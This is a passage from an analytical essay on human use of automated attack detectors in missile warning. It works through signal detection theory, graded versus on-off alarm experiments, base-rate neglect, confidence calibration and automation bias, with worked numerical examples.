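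The value of an "unknown" label as evidence of an attack depends on how often it appears when there is no attack. Suppose the detector would label half of attacks "unknown". If it also gives that label to 18% of other events, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.18, or about 2.8. With a base rate of one attack in 1,000 events, the label raises the probability of attack from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If the detector labels 61% of other events "unknown", the ratio is about 0.8, and the label slightly lowers the probability. In both cases, a crew would be wrong to treat "unknown" as a threat, but also wrong to ignore it, because the event still needs an explanation.

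The wording could reduce the confusion. A crew that reads "Between launch and wildfire, radar view in four minutes" has a reason to wait, while a crew that reads "Unlike past events, lighting outside the tested range" has a reason to distrust the classification and look at the picture.

### Learning to defer

Abstention makes sense only if the crew can judge the event better than the detector. Chow's rule takes this for granted by giving every abstention the same fixed cost. In learning to defer, the developer trains the system to predict whether people would do better on each event. If all errors cost the same, the system hands an event over when

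P(crew is right | data) − cost of asking > P(detector is right | data)

For example, a detector might report 70% confidence in its answer on a blurred image that crews judge correctly only 60% of the time. A rule based on the detector's confidence alone might hand the image to the crew, but a system that has learned to defer would use the detector's answer. On a research rocket, the detector might be right 95% of the time and the crew 99%, because the crew also has launch notices. The system would hand this event to the crew if the penalty for asking is less than four percentage points of accuracy.

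To learn this rule, the system needs many events for which developers have the sensor data, the crew's own judgment and the true answer. A warning center could collect such records for hot spots and launches, but it would need roughly 300 events of the same kind to reliably tell 95% accuracy from 99%. No such records exist for attacks. Petrov's decision is a single case, and much of his reasoning relied on politics and the system's history, which were not in the satellite data.

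Learning to defer also assumes that the crew will perform as it did when the records were made. Deferral can change that performance, because a system that keeps all the easy events leaves the crew with less practice and a harder mix of cases. A crew that judged one event at a time in training may do worse with 20 at once. The developer must also record judgments that the crew makes without seeing the detector's advice, or the records will partly measure how often the crew follows the detector.

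The rule for handing events over is itself a learned classifier, so it can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar event for the same reasons as the detector. People also misjudge what is unfamiliar. Before Rozumnyi and colleagues built their test, reviewers had marked 474 ImageNet pictures as belonging to none of the 1,000 classes. When annotators re-examined the pictures with more evidence, they found an object from a known class in 197 of them.

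Crews can judge the same warning differently, so a single error rate does not describe them all. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognized the order as an error, and the remaining center put its unit on alert.

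## Graded alarms compared with on-off alarms

An on-off alarm sounds whenever the detector's score for an event passes a threshold. A likelihood alarm has several grades, such as "possible launch" and "probable launch", that show how probable the event is. If the grades subdivide the two states of an on-off alarm, they contain all of its information and more, so a crew that used them perfectly could never do worse than with the on-off alarm. In experiments, people have sometimes done better with grades and often about equally well, but in one recent study they did much worse. The experiments used simulated cockpits, a simulated chemical plant, a cell-screening task and baggage X-rays.

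### Sensitivity and the criterion

Researchers analyze such experiments with signal detection theory. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, traces one of its first uses in the study of human perception to the radar operators of the Second World War, who had to decide whether a spot on the screen was an aircraft or noise. The theory assumes that each event gives the observer evidence of some strength. This strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 for noise and higher for real events. The distance between the two averages is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen level, called the criterion.

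An observer with a d′ of 2 could use any of these criteria:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |

Experimenters see only the two rates and work backwards from them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. In the second row, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1, so d′ is 2. The other rows give the same result. The hypothetical attack detector from the first section, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, has a d′ of about 4.4.

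Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory measures accuracy and bias separately, and does so in the same way for a person, a machine or the two together. An experimenter can therefore tell whether an alarm has made people better at recognizing real events or only more willing to say "yes".

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. If half of all events are real and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion for the observer in the table is 1. If only one event in ten is real, it rises to 2.1, because the evidence must be nine times as probable for a real event as for noise.

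### A machine followed by a person

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied the theory to flight decks and control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person then checks the data and decides. In their model, the machine and the person each receive a noisy signal, and the two signals are partly correlated.

Suppose the person and the machine each have a d′ of 2, their errors are independent, half of all events are real and both kinds of error are equally bad. Alone, each would be right 84.1% of the time. An alarm from the machine has a likelihood ratio of 0.841 / 0.159, or 5.3, so it raises the odds of a real event from 1 to 5.3. The person should then accept weaker evidence by lowering the criterion from 1 to 0.17. Without an alarm, the person should raise it to 1.83. With these two criteria, the person is right 90.3% of the time. A person who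 always kept the criterion at 1 would still be right only 84.1% of the time.

The gain shrinks if the person and the machine tend to make the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best sensitivity they can reach together is 2 × √(2 / (1 + ρ)), which is 2.83 for independent errors, 2.31 for a correlation of 0.5 and 2 for a correlation of 1. An officer who looks at the same infrared picture as the detector therefore adds less than one who has a radar track.

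Engineers usually set an alarm's threshold to get the best hit and false alarm rates from the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this setting does not give the best performance for the machine and the person together. Suppose one event in ten is real and everything else is as before. The machine alone makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 2.1, where it misjudges 7.0% of events. A person who combines this alarm perfectly with independent evidence misjudges 5.1%. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 raises the machine's own errors to 10.0% but cuts the pair's errors to 4.7%, because the machine flags more of the real events that look doubtful and the person can reject most of the extra false alarms.

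This calculation assumes that the person examines every event with equal care. Sorkin and Woods found that the result is highly sensitive to how the person monitors, and they advise setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. A busy person may skim or ignore frequent alarms, so a higher threshold can be better. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites the same analysis as showing that the person and machine together may outperform the person alone only when the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low. An engineer therefore has to test the threshold with the people who will use the alarm.

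### How much an on-off alarm leaves out

An on-off alarm with a threshold of 1 sounds the same whether the evidence has strength 1.1 or 3. With a d′ of 2, the likelihood ratios are 1.2 and 55, so the first is hardly any evidence and the second is strong evidence. The table shows the share of correct decisions a person could reach with different amounts of this information, under the first set of assumptions above (half of events are real, errors are independent, and d′ is 2 for both).

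| Information from the machine | Best possible share correct |
|---|---|
| None | 84.1% |
| On-off alarm, threshold at 1 | 90.3% |
| Three grades, thresholds at 0.625 and 1.375 | 91.2% |
| Four grades, thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 | 91.6% |
| Exact strength of the evidence | 92.1% |

The on-off alarm provides about three-quarters of the possible gain, and going from two states to four adds only 1.3 percentage points. Even if everyone used the grades perfectly, an experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss a difference that small. Any large effect in such an experiment, good or bad, probably comes from how people divide their attention or respond to the display.

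### Benefits for people with several tasks

Grades could also help a busy person decide which alarms deserve attention. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988, in an experiment described by Colcombe (2006) in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*. Participants performed an easy or hard tracking task while making diagnostic decisions with the help of an alarm. The alarm was either on-off or had four states: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". People tracked equally well with either alarm, so the extra information apparently took no attention away from tracking. When the tracking was hard, they made better diagnostic decisions with the graded alarm. The experiment was exploratory, with only four participants.

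Later experiments with more people found larger benefits. Bustamante (2005), in *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, had 30 students do tracking, resource management and system monitoring tasks at the same time. Those with a likelihood alarm had a higher d′ and responded to more of the true alarms, whether the workload was low or high.

Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, varied the probability of an engine malfunction. Their 40 participants flew simulated 20-minute flights and decided whether to respond to each engine alarm or ignore it. When the probability was 10%, accuracy was 0.51 with the on-off alarm and 0.77 with the graded one. When it was 90%, accuracy was 0.50 with both, because participants responded to practically every alarm, true or false. The experiment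 measured only the decision to look into an alarm, not whether people then made the right correction, which would be the more important step in missile warning.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), sixty people worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they calculated orders while an alarm system checked a container of product every eight seconds. The on-off alarm showed red or green. The graded alarm began alerting at the same threshold but split its alerts into amber warnings and red alarms. For every 100 containers, it gave 16 red alarms, of which 14 were true. Half of the participants could also open a picture of the raw data, which showed 15 marks for a good container and 16 for a faulty one.

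People with the graded alarm did better at both tasks and trusted the system more. With either alarm, access to the raw data improved decisions about containers. Checking the data slowed the ordering work with the on-off alarm but not with the graded one, probably because people could save their checks for the amber warnings. Results were best when people had both the graded alarm and the raw data.

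### Cockpits, cells and baggage

Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. To simulate flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, and they also watched a display of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half came within three miles, which counted as a conflict. The on-off alert was right about 75% of the time. The graded alert added a middle level for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away.

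In the first experiment, the on-off alert missed as many conflicts as it falsely reported. Graded alerts did not help pilots detect conflicts better, and average tracking error was higher with them (282 compared with 265). In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold so that false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one. Graded alerts reduced the pilots' sensitivity when tracking was difficult, and visual graded alerts also slowed their responses.

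Colcombe's dissertation reports four cockpit experiments, and the first two appear to be the ones in the article. Both conclude that graded alarms did not remove the harm done by the extra false alarms, but they differ on what that harm was. According to the dissertation's abstract, more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory, but the article reports that tracking error fell from 274 to 245 with the lower threshold.

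The pilots' d′ in detecting conflicts also rose from 1.89 to 3.38 between the two experiments, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. The alert had a d′ of only about 1.5 in the second experiment. If the pilots' errors were independent of the alert's, the pilots would have needed an unaided d′ of about 3.0 to reach 3.38 with the alert. The pilots in the first experiment reached only 1.89 with a similar alert, so the threshold is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

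In a University of Illinois thesis, *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) tested how far apart the thresholds of a graded aid should be. Five groups of 23 students looked for an abnormal cell in images that appeared for two seconds. Half of the images contained one. Every aid had a d′ of 2.

| Aid | Share of images it judged | Share of those judgments that were right |
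|---|---|---|
| On-off | 100% | 84% |
| Graded, narrow middle band | 82% | 90% |
| Graded, medium middle band | 64% | 94% |
| Graded, wide middle band | 47% | 96% |

For the other images, the graded aids gave no judgment. Students with an aid did clearly better than those without one. Those with graded aids did slightly better than those with the on-off aid, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15), and the width of the middle band made no significant difference. This is unsurprising given the arithmetic of the previous example. A person with a d′ of 2 who used the aids perfectly would be right 90.3% of the time with the on-off aid, 91.2% with the narrow or medium band and 90.1% with the wide band. Results can be worse with the wide band than with the on-off aid because the wide-band aid gives no judgment on more than half of the images.

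The most negative result comes from baggage screening. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, analyzed data from 18 graduate students, six at each of three levels of machine reliability. Each student judged 100 images with each type of alarm and had up to nine seconds per image. Thirty percent of the bags contained a forbidden item. The on-off alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe".

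The students' sensitivity (d′) rose steadily with the machine's reliability when they used the on-off alarm. With the graded alarm, it was highest at 80% reliability and lowest at 90%, where it averaged 1.87. The machine alone had a d′ of 2.56 at 90% reliability, so the students would have done better by always following its output.

Lack of information cannot explain the drop. At 90% reliability, the expected numbers of bags with each message were as follows:

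| Message | With a forbidden item | Without one | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had the same information as the on-off alarm gave. Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages, which appeared on only 16 of every 100 bags, caused stress and confusion without adding much. The wording may also have contributed, because Zhou's instructions gave "Danger" the same meaning in both alarms, but 89% of the bags that the graded alarm marked "Danger" contained an item, compared with only 79% for the on-off alarm.

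The study is too small to settle much. Each student's d′ is based on about 30 dangerous bags, so detecting 28 instead of 27 would raise it by about 0.2. The difference between graded and on-off alarms was significant only at 90% reliability, and the rise and fall across the three levels of the graded alarm was not significant. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the machine, although the paper reports nearly the same outcome for a whole group.

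### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways, so no single explanation is certain. Workload probably matters, because grades can help people decide what to neglect. The students in Zhou's experiment had only one task and had to judge every bag, so the grades could not save them any work. But when tracking was hard, grades showed a benefit in 1988 and a drawback in the cockpit experiments, so workload alone cannot explain the results.

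The meaning of the grades could explain part of that contrast. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the cockpit alert was a likelihood alarm, since its levels indicated how close an aircraft would pass. The middle level covered both near misses and narrow conflicts, so it marked the cases that were hardest for the pilots to judge without indicating which was more likely. In the chemical plant, however, a red alarm was almost always right, so people could act on it without checking.

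Access to raw data makes an amber warning more useful because people can use the data to resolve their uncertainty. The chemical plant's data showed immediately whether a warning was correct. The cockpit pilots had a traffic display, but they had to use it to judge the paths of moving aircraft while tracking. In the cell-screening task, a student whose aid gave no judgment had only the same two-second view as everyone else.

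How much graded alarms can improve on on-off alarms depends on the detector's reliability and the base rate. If nearly every alarm is true, as in Clark and Bustamante's 90% condition, people respond to all of them regardless of grade. If the detector is much better than the person, people can rarely do better than obeying it, and extra messages mainly give them more occasions to overrule it. Grades help most when many alarms are false but some are true, and when the detector can distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

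It is harder to judge how many grades an alarm should have. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested three and four grades against an on-off alarm in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, and noted that nobody had yet compared different numbers of grades. In a later comparison, *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey suggested that people might simplify a four-grade alarm by responding to two of its grades in the same way. A crew that did this would in effect have three grades, and on the ideal figures above it would lose only about half a percentage point. That is a reason to use few grades and give each a different response.

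### How efficiently people use an aid

Real users can do worse with an aid than without one, although a statistically ideal user never would, because they could ignore bad advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the finding that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. In its experiment, people performed a detection task with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. The paper compares their performance with models of how people combine evidence, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient.

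Zhou's results allow a rough comparison of the same kind. Zhou estimates that most students would have had a d′ of about 2 without help. If that is right, and if their errors were independent of the machine's, the third column shows the best possible results with the on-off alarm.

| Machine reliability | Machine alone | Best possible with on-off alarm | Students with on-off alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
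| 70% | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

At the two higher levels, the students came close to the best possible result. At 70%, they seem to have done worse than they would have without the machine. With the graded alarm at 90%, their d′ of 1.87 was more than a point below what they could have reached by using even the on-off information perfectly. The comparison depends on the estimate of 2, which Zhou's experiment did not measure directly.

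Other research has found the same two kinds of loss. Wickens and Colcombe report that people using an aid more reliable than they are usually do better than they would alone, but worse than if they always followed the aid. When an aid's reliability falls below about 75%, people may keep depending on it even though they would do better to ignore it. In an experiment that Swanson describes, people who usually agreed with an 80% reliable aid were right about 80% of the time, and those who agreed less often did worse.

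One source of inefficiency is probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Suppose 80% of alarms are real, missing an attack is as bad as responding to a false alarm, and a person has no other evidence. Responding to every alarm is then right 80% of the time, while responding to a random 80% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When 95% of alarms are real, matching lowers accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. Graded alarms could therefore reduce this loss by separating nearly certain alarms from very doubtful ones.

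Grades may also affect whether people use an aid at all. Jason McCarley, who supervised Swanson's thesis, had found in a simulated baggage task that people were more willing to use a graded aid than an on-off one. Among graded aids of equal sensitivity, they preferred the one that gave a judgment more often. Widening the uncertain band to make the remaining alarms more accurate could therefore lead people to consult the aid less, which would offset some of the benefit.

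### Grades for very rare events

Real events were far more common in these experiments than attacks are in practice. Real events made up half of the cell images, about half of the aircraft and 30% of the bags, and even Clark and Bustamante's lowest engine malfunction rate was 10%.

A grade's name can be badly misleading when the base rate is lower. Zhou's 90% reliable machine showed "Danger" for 80% of the bags with a forbidden item and about 4% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 19. Because 30% of the bags contained an item, "Danger" was right 89% of the time. If one bag in 1,000 contained an item, the same message from the same machine would be right only 2% of the time. A warning organization therefore could not reuse a laboratory's thresholds and labels.

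The possible benefit of grades is also much larger for rare events. The hypothetical attack detector with a d′ of 4.4 sounds its alarm when the evidence exceeds about 3.1. If one event in a million is an attack, an alarm raises the probability to only 0.09%. Suppose the designer adds a second threshold at 5. If the bell curves are accurate, 26% of attacks would produce evidence above it, but only about three in ten million other events would. The upper grade would then mean a 48% probability of attack and the lower grade 0.06%, while an on-off alarm would give the crew the same signal for both.

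But that 48% depends on the far end of a bell curve, which nobody has measured. Checking it would take about ten million harmless events, by the rule of three. If one harmless event in 100,000 reached the upper grade because of a computer fault or a simulated attack, the probability of attack would drop from 48% to under 3%.

Laboratory participants could also learn from practice what the grades meant. In the chemical plant experiment, they had 60 practice trials in which a sound followed every wrong decision. Missile crews can get similar practice with real launches but not with real attacks, so the positive results are more relevant to grades for "launch" than to grades for "attack".

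The chemical plant result supports giving crews access to the underlying sensor data along with the grade, as the crews had in June 1980. But a worker at the plant could settle any doubt by opening a picture, while a missile crew may have to wait several minutes for a radar to detect the object.

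## How people read and act on a confidence figure

A crew member who sees "95% confidence" on a display has to work out what the 95% describes. It could be the share of real attacks that the detector catches, the share of its alarms that are real, the probability that this event is an attack, or a general rating of the machine. For the same detector, some of these figures can be close to 100% and others close to zero.

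### Several percentages for one machine

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport officer whose screening aid is right 95% of the time. It raises an alarm for 95% of bags with a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags without one. One bag in 100 contains a threat, so among 10,000 bags the aid correctly flags 95 of the 100 with a threat and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900.

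| What "95%" could mean | Calculation | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Share of harmless bags passed | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 9,500 / 10,000 | 95% |
| Predictive value of an alarm | 95 / 590 | 16% |
| Predictive value of silence | 9,405 / 9,410 | 99.95% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this aid as 95% accurate, but an officer who concluded that a flagged bag has a 95% chance of containing a threat would overestimate the chance by a factor of six. This mistake is called base-rate neglect because the officer does not account for how rare threats are. Du and colleagues explain that people may not know the base rate, or may ignore it when they do, and that they also confuse the probability of an alarm given a threat with the probability of a threat given an alarm.

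Even the correct figure is easy to misuse. Every flagged bag has the same 16% chance of containing a threat, so if one is worth opening, they all are. Yet Du and colleagues write that, leaving aside the consequences of missing a threat, the officer would need to check only 16 of every 100 flagged bags. The officer can't know which 16 contain threats until someone has opened all 100.

Using counts instead of percentages can reduce reasoning errors, though not eliminate them. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately from natural frequencies, such as "95 of 590 flagged bags", than from probabilities. A warning display could show that about one in six alarms of a certain kind came from a launch, and the crew could compare that with its own log.

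### From a number to a word

Officers may replace a confidence figure with a grade, such as "medium" or "high", before they pass it on. This shortens the message but discards information that the next command post may need.

Suppose an organization uses "low" for any probability of attack below 10%. One event has a probability of one in a million and another has 5%, so the organization reports both to the commander as "low". A radar alarm with a likelihood ratio of 900 would raise the first probability to 0.09% and the second to 98%. A commander who received only the word "low" could not tell these two situations apart, even after the alarm.

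Replacing a confidence figure with a word can also change the meaning of the report. Under the older US rule that Marsh describes, an officer who saw 95% from a single infrared detector and reported "high confidence" would have told the commander that a radar had also confirmed the missile.

An organization can attach a procedure to each verbal grade, and people are unlikely to mistake "medium" for a precise measurement. These are good reasons to send a grade along with the number, but not in place of it.

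The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the general point that how analysts communicate a risk affects the decision. In one exercise, the same people gave different impressions in words and in numbers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in 2024 with 36 nuclear experts, country specialists, skilled forecasters and others. Participants read about invented crises with North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the probability of escalation from each of several thresholds to the next, the last being a nuclear strike on a US state.

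In discussion, most participants stressed how uncertain the course of a crisis would be, but the probabilities they gave implied much more confidence. On average, they gave a probability of 70 to 75% that a war ending in such a strike would have followed one particular sequence of thresholds. There were 16 possible sequences, so each would have had a probability of about 6% if all were equally likely. Participants also disagreed about which sequence was most likely, with five to eight different ones chosen for each crisis. The Carnegie researchers leave open whether the words or the numbers were more reliable. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, so their numbers may not have reflected their beliefs.

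### Nuclear probabilities in government

The same workshops show how hard it would be to agree on a base rate for a crisis. In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a nuclear strike on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Part of such a spread comes from multiplying probabilities. If one person gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 1%, their estimates differ by a factor of ten at each step, but their results differ by a factor of 100,000 (one in 100,000 versus one in ten billion). Experts in different fields did not differ systematically, so a government could not solve the problem by asking only nuclear specialists or only forecasters.

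None of the participants was a serving official. The Carnegie Endowment relies on reported cases to show how policymakers use such numbers. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence judged in the fall of 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon", and the United States began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The 50% applied only if the encirclement happened, and officials can easily drop that condition when they repeat the figure or replace it with a word.

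In early 2025, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that even a rise in the probability of nuclear use from 5% to 15% mattered because nothing was more serious. He was partly explaining why the United States had been reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Both cases suggest that leaders may change policy at probabilities no warning officer would call "high". That is reasonable when the possible harm is so large, and it is another argument against a scale that labels everything below some cutoff "low".

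The Carnegie researchers advise leaders to ask for the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and to ask each adviser which path to nuclear use seems most likely. They concede that few leaders are comfortable with probabilities and that a crisis leaves little time. A missile warning leaves almost no time, so officials would need to have this discussion beforehand.

### Compliance and reliance

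Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two responses to a detector. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means staying passive when it is silent. People who have experienced many false alarms tend to comply less, and people who have experienced misses tend to rely less.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that blind compliance, in which people act on an alarm without checking it, rose with the predictive value of alarms (regression coefficient 0.74). Blind reliance, in which people trust the detector's silence without checking, rose with the predictive value of silence (0.89). If these coefficients are ordinary slopes, a rise of ten percentage points in predictive value goes with about seven more points of compliance or nine more points of reliance. People also checked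 the evidence more often when the detector performed worse.

Attack-warning crews see far more false alarms than missed attacks. With no real attacks on record, a crew has good reason to doubt an attack alarm. But if one event in a million is an attack, a detector that misses half of all attacks is still right 99.99995% of the times it gives no alarm. A crew could use it for decades without seeing a miss, and nothing they saw would make them rely less on its silence.

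### Which figure to show

Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested which kind of percentage helps people most. Their 60 participants used a joystick to control a simulated swarm of drones while a detector searched the drones' photographs for a person. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and 30% of trials contained a threat. Participants had to leave the flight display to check the photographs, so every check made their flying worse. Each participant used two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time.

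One group learned the detectors' overall accuracy, a second learned the predictive values of alarms and silence, and a third learned the hit rate and the share of harmless cases correctly passed. The table shows how often participants followed the detector without checking.

| Information given | Reliance, 74% detector | Reliance, 90% detector | Compliance, 74% detector | Compliance, 90% detector |
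|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 18% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 32% | 58% |
| Hit rate and share of harmless cases passed | 38% | 60% | 33% | 55% |

The kind of information participants had clearly affected their reliance on the detector, but its effects on compliance and on the accuracy of threat detection were not statistically significant. Participants who knew only the detector's hit rate and the share of harmless cases it passed flew worst, because they kept looking away from the flight display to check its silences, which were almost always correct. The better information therefore helped by freeing attention for flying. Participants said they found the flying boring and preferred looking at the photographs, which may explain why compliance was so low in every group.

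Participants' combined scores are better evidence than their reliance rates that knowing the predictive values helped. With the 90% detector, participants averaged 12.2 points a trial when they knew the predictive values and 11.4 when they knew the hit rate and the share of harmless cases passed. Du and colleagues consider reliance rates of 84% and 91% close to ideal because the detector's silences were correct 92% and 97% of the time. But this standard amounts to probability matching, and participants who could not tell a doubtful silence from a safe one would have scored best by checking every silence or none.

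The researchers recommend against showing hit rates by themselves. That is good advice for alarms, but a crew watching for very rare attacks also needs to know the miss rate. Because attacks are so rare, the predictive value of silence would be high enough to reassure the crew even if the detector missed half of them.

Earlier experiments had mixed results, which Du and colleagues attribute partly to the experiments using "likelihood" to mean different things. In a simulated combat task, soldiers' identification equipment could recognize friends but labelled everyone else "unknown". Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that people used the equipment better when they knew how often that label was right. Fletcher and colleagues added rings to a sonar display to show the probability of a target, but people became no better at telling targets from noise.

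Most of these figures described the machine in general, whereas an attack-warning score would change from event to event. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter studied a confidence figure that changed, using a neural network as the aid. Du and colleagues list that study among the experiments in which such information improved people's trust in the aid and their use of it, and note that few others used a real algorithm. Most experimenters chose the error rates of an imaginary machine instead.

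Experience can partly replace likelihood information. In Schuler's experiments, people adjusted their checking as they learned the outcome of each trial, and those who also had likelihood information adjusted slightly faster.

### When the confidence is wrong

The Michigan participants received accurate percentages. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which the AI's stated confidence was too high for some participants, too low for others and accurate for the rest. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the problem. (These percentages fit groups of 42, in which 11 and 12 people would have noticed.) Most of the others thought the confidence was appropriate.

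People adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the accurate AI. Their rate of misuse, a measure of overreliance, was 41% compared with 28%, a large effect of about one standard deviation. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so a commander could not detect the same problem in a warning crew by asking whether it trusted the detector.

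A crew told only that its detector is overconfident would have reason to doubt its scores but would not know how much to lower them, and could easily discount a good alarm too much. If a 90% score should be 85%, the error hardly matters, but if it should be 50%, the error matters a great deal. Telling the crew the corrected figure, or at least how often past 90% scores were right, would be more useful.

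Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite experiments by Chong and colleagues in which self-confidence was the strongest influence on whether people accepted an AI's suggestions. People often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and then relied even more on a poor AI. This result concerns the AI's performance, not its displayed confidence, but a similar cycle could occur when a detector gives wrong answers with scores of 99%. If such scores keep contradicting an officer's correct doubts, the officer may stop raising those doubts.

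### A calibrated score that does not fit its user

A perfectly calibrated score can still mislead the person using it, because calibration doesn't depend on what that person already knows. Suppose an officer forms an opinion of each event from other information, such as launch notices and the raw image, before seeing the detector's score. The table divides 400 events into cells of 100 and shows how many in each cell are real launches.

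| | Officer doubtful | Officer fairly sure |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 30% | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Score of 70% | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The score is calibrated, because 60 of the 200 events scored at 30% are launches and so are 140 of the 200 scored at 70%. But when the officer is fairly sure, events scored at 70% are less likely to be launches than events scored at 30%. Solar glare could cause this pattern by making both the detector and the officer too confident, and thin cloud could lower the detector's score for launches that the officer recognizes from a notice.

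If both kinds of error are equally bad, the officer should report a launch whenever its probability is above 50%. Following the score alone gives the right answer for 70% of events. Reporting a launch unless the score is low and the officer is also doubtful gives the right answer for 75%. The best rule reaches 77.5%, but officers are unlikely to guess it from the display, because it requires a fairly sure officer to report a launch when the score is 30% but not when it is 70%.

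Human-aligned calibration is meant to prevent this. It requires that the probability of a real event never fall when the detector's score or the user's own confidence rises. One way to achieve it is multicalibration, with cases grouped by the user's level of confidence. In the example, the developer would calibrate the scores separately for doubtful and fairly sure officers, and the display would show 0%, 60%, 95% or 45%. An officer could then simply report every event above 50%.

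The officer would have to enter an opinion before seeing the score, which takes time and may be impractical when a submarine-launched missile is minutes away. Officers also differ, so a correction fitted to one could be wrong for another.

### Changing the score to change behavior

A designer could instead deliberately miscalibrate the score. In the previous section's experiments, people with an aid more reliable than themselves usually did worse than they would have by always following it. If people give good advice too little weight, an exaggerated score might lead them to better decisions.

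Suppose officers give the detector's evidence half its proper weight, which can be described as taking the square root of its odds. When a calibrated score is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, they act as if the odds were 3 to 1, or 75%. If the display showed 98.8% instead, or 81 to 1, they would act on the correct odds of 9 to 1. Their decisions would improve even though only 90% of alarms marked 98.8% were real.

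Exaggerating the score works only as long as everyone discounts it in the same way. A new officer who believed the 98.8% would overestimate the odds ninefold, and so would software at another command post that combined the score with radar data. If the crew discovered the exaggeration, it would discount the scores further, and the designer would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. The misuse experiment points to another risk, since most people in it did not notice inflated confidence and followed bad advice more often because of it.

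For attack warning, it is better to keep the displayed probability accurate and change the training or the rules for responding to it. A commander can decide that 90% is enough for a certain precaution without pretending that it is 98.8%. Engineers could also keep comparing the displayed probabilities with real launches.

### Cadets and the public

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn tested it in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

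People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. The group with the most background is small, since only about 25 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice should have been right.

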